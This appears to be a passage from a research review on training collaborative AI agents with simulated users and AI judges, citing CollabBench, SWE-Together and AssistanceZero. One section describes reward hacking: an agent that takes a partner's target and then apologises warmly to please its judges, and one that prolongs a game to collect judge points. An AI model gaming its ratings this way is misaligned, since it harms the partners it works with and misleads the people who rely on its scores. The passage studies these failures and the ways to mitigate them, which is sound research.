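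One reason may be that simulated users are too easy to work with. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that they were more polite than real users and asked more questions. They were also particularly poor substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so an agent tested only with simulated users could work worse for some groups without anyone noticing.

Simulated users can be convincing, though. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared pairs of programming sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user. They mistook the simulated user for the real one 46 per cent of the time, which was not reliably different from guessing. But a convincing simulator can still be a poor training partner if it leaves out the confusing requests and sudden changes of plan that an agent needs to learn to handle.

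### Agents that learn to please their judges

An agent trained on ratings learns to do whatever raises them. For example, it might take a target its partner wanted and then apologise warmly. If judges give more weight to the apology than to the lost target, the agent will learn to do both, which will raise its rating but lower its partner's score.

The rewards in *CollabBench* show how easily such an incentive can arise. In the household game, going from 60 to 61 steps lowers the task reward by about 0.015, but even a very low score of 0.1 from the judge adds 0.025. An agent that maximised the sum would do better to prolong the game than to finish it. The researchers largely avoided this by using a discount factor of 0.01, which makes rewards from later steps count for almost nothing. They also combined the message bonus with the judge's score so that empty chatter would earn little. They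 acknowledge that reward hacking remains an open problem and that language models can still fall back on template-like messages.

The choice of judge matters too. On a sample of 25 combinations of player type and task, DeepSeek-V3.1's helpfulness ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.75, while those of the smaller Qwen2.5-14B correlated at only 0.28. An agent trained on the smaller model's ratings could learn behaviour far from what people find helpful.

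AssistanceZero avoids this problem in training because its reward depends on the actual house, not on anyone's opinion of the agent. This is possible only because the designers have the blueprint. Without one, designers can at least test the agent with judges that were not used in training. Suh and colleagues trained their agent with two language models as judges and evaluated it with three others and real people.
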